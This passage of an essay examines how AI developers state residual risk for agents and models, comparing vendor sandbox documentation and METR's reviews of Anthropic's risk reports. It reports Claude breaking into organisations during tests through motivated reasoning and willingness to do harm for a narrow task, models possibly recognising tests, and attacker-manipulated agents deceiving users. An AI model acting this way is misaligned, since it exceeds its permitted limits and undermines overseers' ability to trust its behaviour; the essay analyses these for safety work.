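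AI companies use similar phrases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for a category of risk from "very low" to "low" after several security incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Readers can see that Anthropic's estimate rose, but they cannot tell from the two phrases alone whether the risk had doubled or grown twentyfold.

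Phrases such as "unlikely" are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" with four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". How far these strengthen one another depends on the probability behind each phrase and on whether the four lines of evidence share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, listed among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, good behaviour in tests could be misleading in the same way for both earlier models and the latest ones.

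The best practice is therefore to give the phrase and the number together. Counts help, since many readers find "60 of 500 attacks" easier to reason about than a percentage alone. But vendors should give numbers only for what someone has measured. Nobody can measure the chance that an attacker will choose a particular developer's laptop next month, and a figure such as 0.03% would suggest knowledge that the vendor does not have. The vendor should say that the probability is unknown and describe the worst damage an attack could do.

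### Ignored warnings and false security

Even a well-worded warning may have no effect. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) studied the lists of permissions that phones showed users before they installed an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the lists during an installation, and in a separate survey only 3% of people correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

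Browser warnings were more effective. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. When warned about insecure connections, they continued 70% of the time in Chrome but only a third of the time in Firefox. One possible reason for the difference is that Firefox could remember an exception permanently, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings.

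People do respond to some warnings, and whether they do depends partly on how the vendor designs them and how often they appear. The approval dialogs of coding agents are closer to the warnings people ignore, because they appear constantly and the actions they ask about are usually harmless. The Frontier Model Forum asks, as an open question, whether dialogs that users click through create an "illusion of oversight".

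A visible control can also make people take more risk. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) found that people who felt more in control of how their personal information would be released were more willing to disclose sensitive details. The extra disclosure could leave them worse off than if they had no control. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) warns of a similar "false sense of control" from carefully written prompts, but this is practical advice, not an experimental result.

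None of these experiments involved coding agents, but the earlier invented figures illustrate how large the effect could be. Without controls, the agent leaks the keys ten times in 100,000 sessions, and a deny rule cuts this to 1.45. Suppose one developer uses test keys and no rule, while another sees the rule, feels protected and leaves the real keys in place. The first can expect to lose $50,000 over those sessions and the second $725,000. The rule works as well as before, but the second developer's confidence in it costs far more than the rule saves.

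This is another reason to put a control's disclaimer where the user switches the control on.

### Statements that vendors have published

Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products "are rarely thoroughly documented", which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Without documentation, a buyer cannot tell an excellent sandbox from a poor one. Willison made an exception for Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude, and decided to try the company's open-source sandbox after reading it. A good statement of residual risk gives readers this kind of basis for a decision.

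The table compares that account with two pages of product documentation.

| Part | Anthropic's account of containment | Zed's sandboxing page | Cursor's guide to its run modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the control stops | Explained for three products | Listed for each kind of access | Listed for each mode and kind of access |
| Against whom | Users, the model and outside attackers | A "malicious or unaligned agent" | Not stated |
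| Assumptions | Partly stated | No exploitable bugs, and careful grants of access | Mainly technical requirements |
| Tests | Some rates, with numbers of attempts | "Tested thoroughly", without results | None |
| Known failures | Four, each with a response | Several routes outside the sandbox | The classifier can err in both directions |
| Worst remaining damage | Compared across the products | Examples only | Not stated |
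| What the user must do | Advice, mostly for people who build agents | Specific steps | Settings the user may change |

Anthropic describes its failures under headings that begin "Risk we missed". For each, it explains what its engineers had believed, what happened and what they changed. This is more useful than a list of fixed bugs, because another company can check whether it holds the same mistaken belief. Anthropic also warns that logs may not reveal a theft by a manipulated agent, since they record only a successful call that the agent was authorised to make. A company that planned to rely on its logs would learn that it needs to inspect content before the agent reads it.

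The account has weaknesses as a statement of risk. Its main text gives the share of overeager actions that auto mode catches, but the share it misses is in a footnote, as is the warning that auto mode is "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". Anthropic gives no confidence intervals. It says that moving Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine has minimal effect on security, but reports no test of this. Administrators would also have to look elsewhere to find which versions contain the fixes.

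Under the heading "How much can I trust the sandbox?", Zed acknowledges that the operating system and Zed's own code may contain bugs, and that the sandbox will not stop an agent from misusing access the user has granted. It also gives examples of how harm could pass through parts of the editor outside the sandbox, and steps the user can take to guard against this.

But Zed leaves important facts out of that answer. A reader has to look in the section on Linux to learn that commands may run unsandboxed if the sandbox cannot start, and in a table of default settings to learn that commands can read most of the file system. Zed also advises users to read the agent's stated reason before approving wider access, and to ask the agent why it needs that access. This helps when the agent has made a mistake, but an agent working for an attacker will give whatever reason the attacker thinks will convince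 the user.

Cursor openly says that its classifier "can make mistakes", but a user cannot tell from this whether the classifier misses one dangerous action in ten or one in ten thousand. Cursor does publish the full list of destinations that sandboxed commands may contact by default, which has nearly 100 entries and includes code-hosting and storage services. An agent can use the services of any destination it is allowed to contact. A reader who knows this can work out from the list how much the default network setting permits, but most readers would need Cursor to explain it.

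The Frontier Model Forum's brief covers a whole industry, so it cannot state the risk of any one product. Its most helpful part divides security work among developers, companies that deploy agents, tool suppliers, outside services and users. The brief also separates controls that enforce fixed limits from those that only make an attack less likely to succeed, and notes that many problems in agent security lack standard benchmarks. Vendors therefore cannot yet give figures that buyers can easily compare.

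The brief's description of CaMeL is less careful. It cites "deterministic rather than probabilistic security guarantees" but omits what an injection can still change, such as which trusted recipient gets a message. A company that built on CaMeL after reading only this description could expect more protection than the design offers.

### Checks by outsiders

A vendor decides which tests to run and which results to publish, so readers have reason to want an outside review. METR has provided several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Those reports concern catastrophic harm, a far more serious matter than the security of keys on a laptop, but in both cases an outsider can examine a developer's reasons for claiming that the remaining risk is low.

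In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

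A rating of "low" does not show why the risk is low, and the reason matters as much as the rating. If good safeguards keep the risk low, the conclusion may still hold for a somewhat more capable model. If the risk is low because the model is not capable enough to do great harm, each new model could overturn the conclusion, so anyone who relies on it has to reassess the risk after every release.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version still led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

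In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from models automating research was very low and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In November, after receiving much more private information, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR added in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

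The public cannot check conclusions based on private information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures let readers see how much of the argument they are taking on trust.

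Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is hard to dismiss, because when a company can veto a review, the public sees only the reviews the company allowed and cannot know whether there were others.

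However, METR's published criticisms are severe enough to show that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. A review like this is good evidence of specific weaknesses, but weaker evidence that no others exist. METR's review is still more independent than another check in the August report, in which Claude reviewed the risk assessment of its own model family.

### Objections to candour

When anyone can install a coding agent, attackers can study their own copy, so a vendor that hides known failures to avoid helping them mostly keeps users from learning about the agent's weaknesses. Cryptographers have long avoided relying on such secrecy, following the principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

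Some details should stay secret, at least for a time. If a flaw has no fix, the vendor can tell users which feature to switch off without explaining how to exploit the flaw. But a sentence such as "tool servers run outside the sandbox" tells an attacker little beyond what they could learn from a few minutes with the product, and it may lead a user to remove a dangerous tool server.

The harder cases are weaknesses that the vendor cannot remove. For example, an attacker might benefit from knowing that security software cannot look inside Cowork's virtual machine. But a company that believes its security software covers every program on its computers needs that information more, because it has no other reason to add monitoring of its own.

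Better evidence, including the Android study, supports the objection that users do not read. That is a reason to make safe choices the default, so that people who read nothing still get them. For instance, the longer statement about the laptop includes a promise that the agent will stop if its sandbox cannot start, which protects every user.

A statement of residual risk can also protect people who never see it, because an administrator may use it to choose settings for thousands of employees, and a reviewer such as Willison may use it to advise many more. A standard format makes their work easier. *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley and colleagues, 2010) reports an online study of 764 people, in which readers found information faster and more accurately in standardised notices than in ordinary privacy policies.

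A vendor can publish its test numbers with the date and version of each test, and state what would make a result invalid, such as a new model or a change in the default settings. Numbers go out of date, as the results for Opus 5 did when Gray Swan built a stronger attacker, but a vendor that omits them for this reason gives readers nothing to compare with later results.

Anthropic's reports on its security tests show the value of dated, specific claims. The July 2026 account of Claude's break-ins at three organisations described a scan of about 141,000 test runs. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the scan had missed. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), those records included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude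 reviewed those, and Anthropic found no other incidents as serious.

The July report described the first search, so readers could understand how that search had missed an incident and how much wider the second one was. If Anthropic had written only that such incidents were rare, the fourth incident would not have contradicted that claim, and nobody outside the company could have seen that the first search was incomplete.

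Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had mainly blamed its test setup and operations. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A reader of the July account might have concluded that checking the network settings was enough, but after the August one they would also have to consider what a model might do the next time a setting was wrong.

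Some parts of a residual risk statement stay valid longer than others. The classifier's miss rate on the laptop could change with the next model, and the list of known failures could change with the next update. The advice to use test keys holds as long as an attacker who got past the controls could read the keys.
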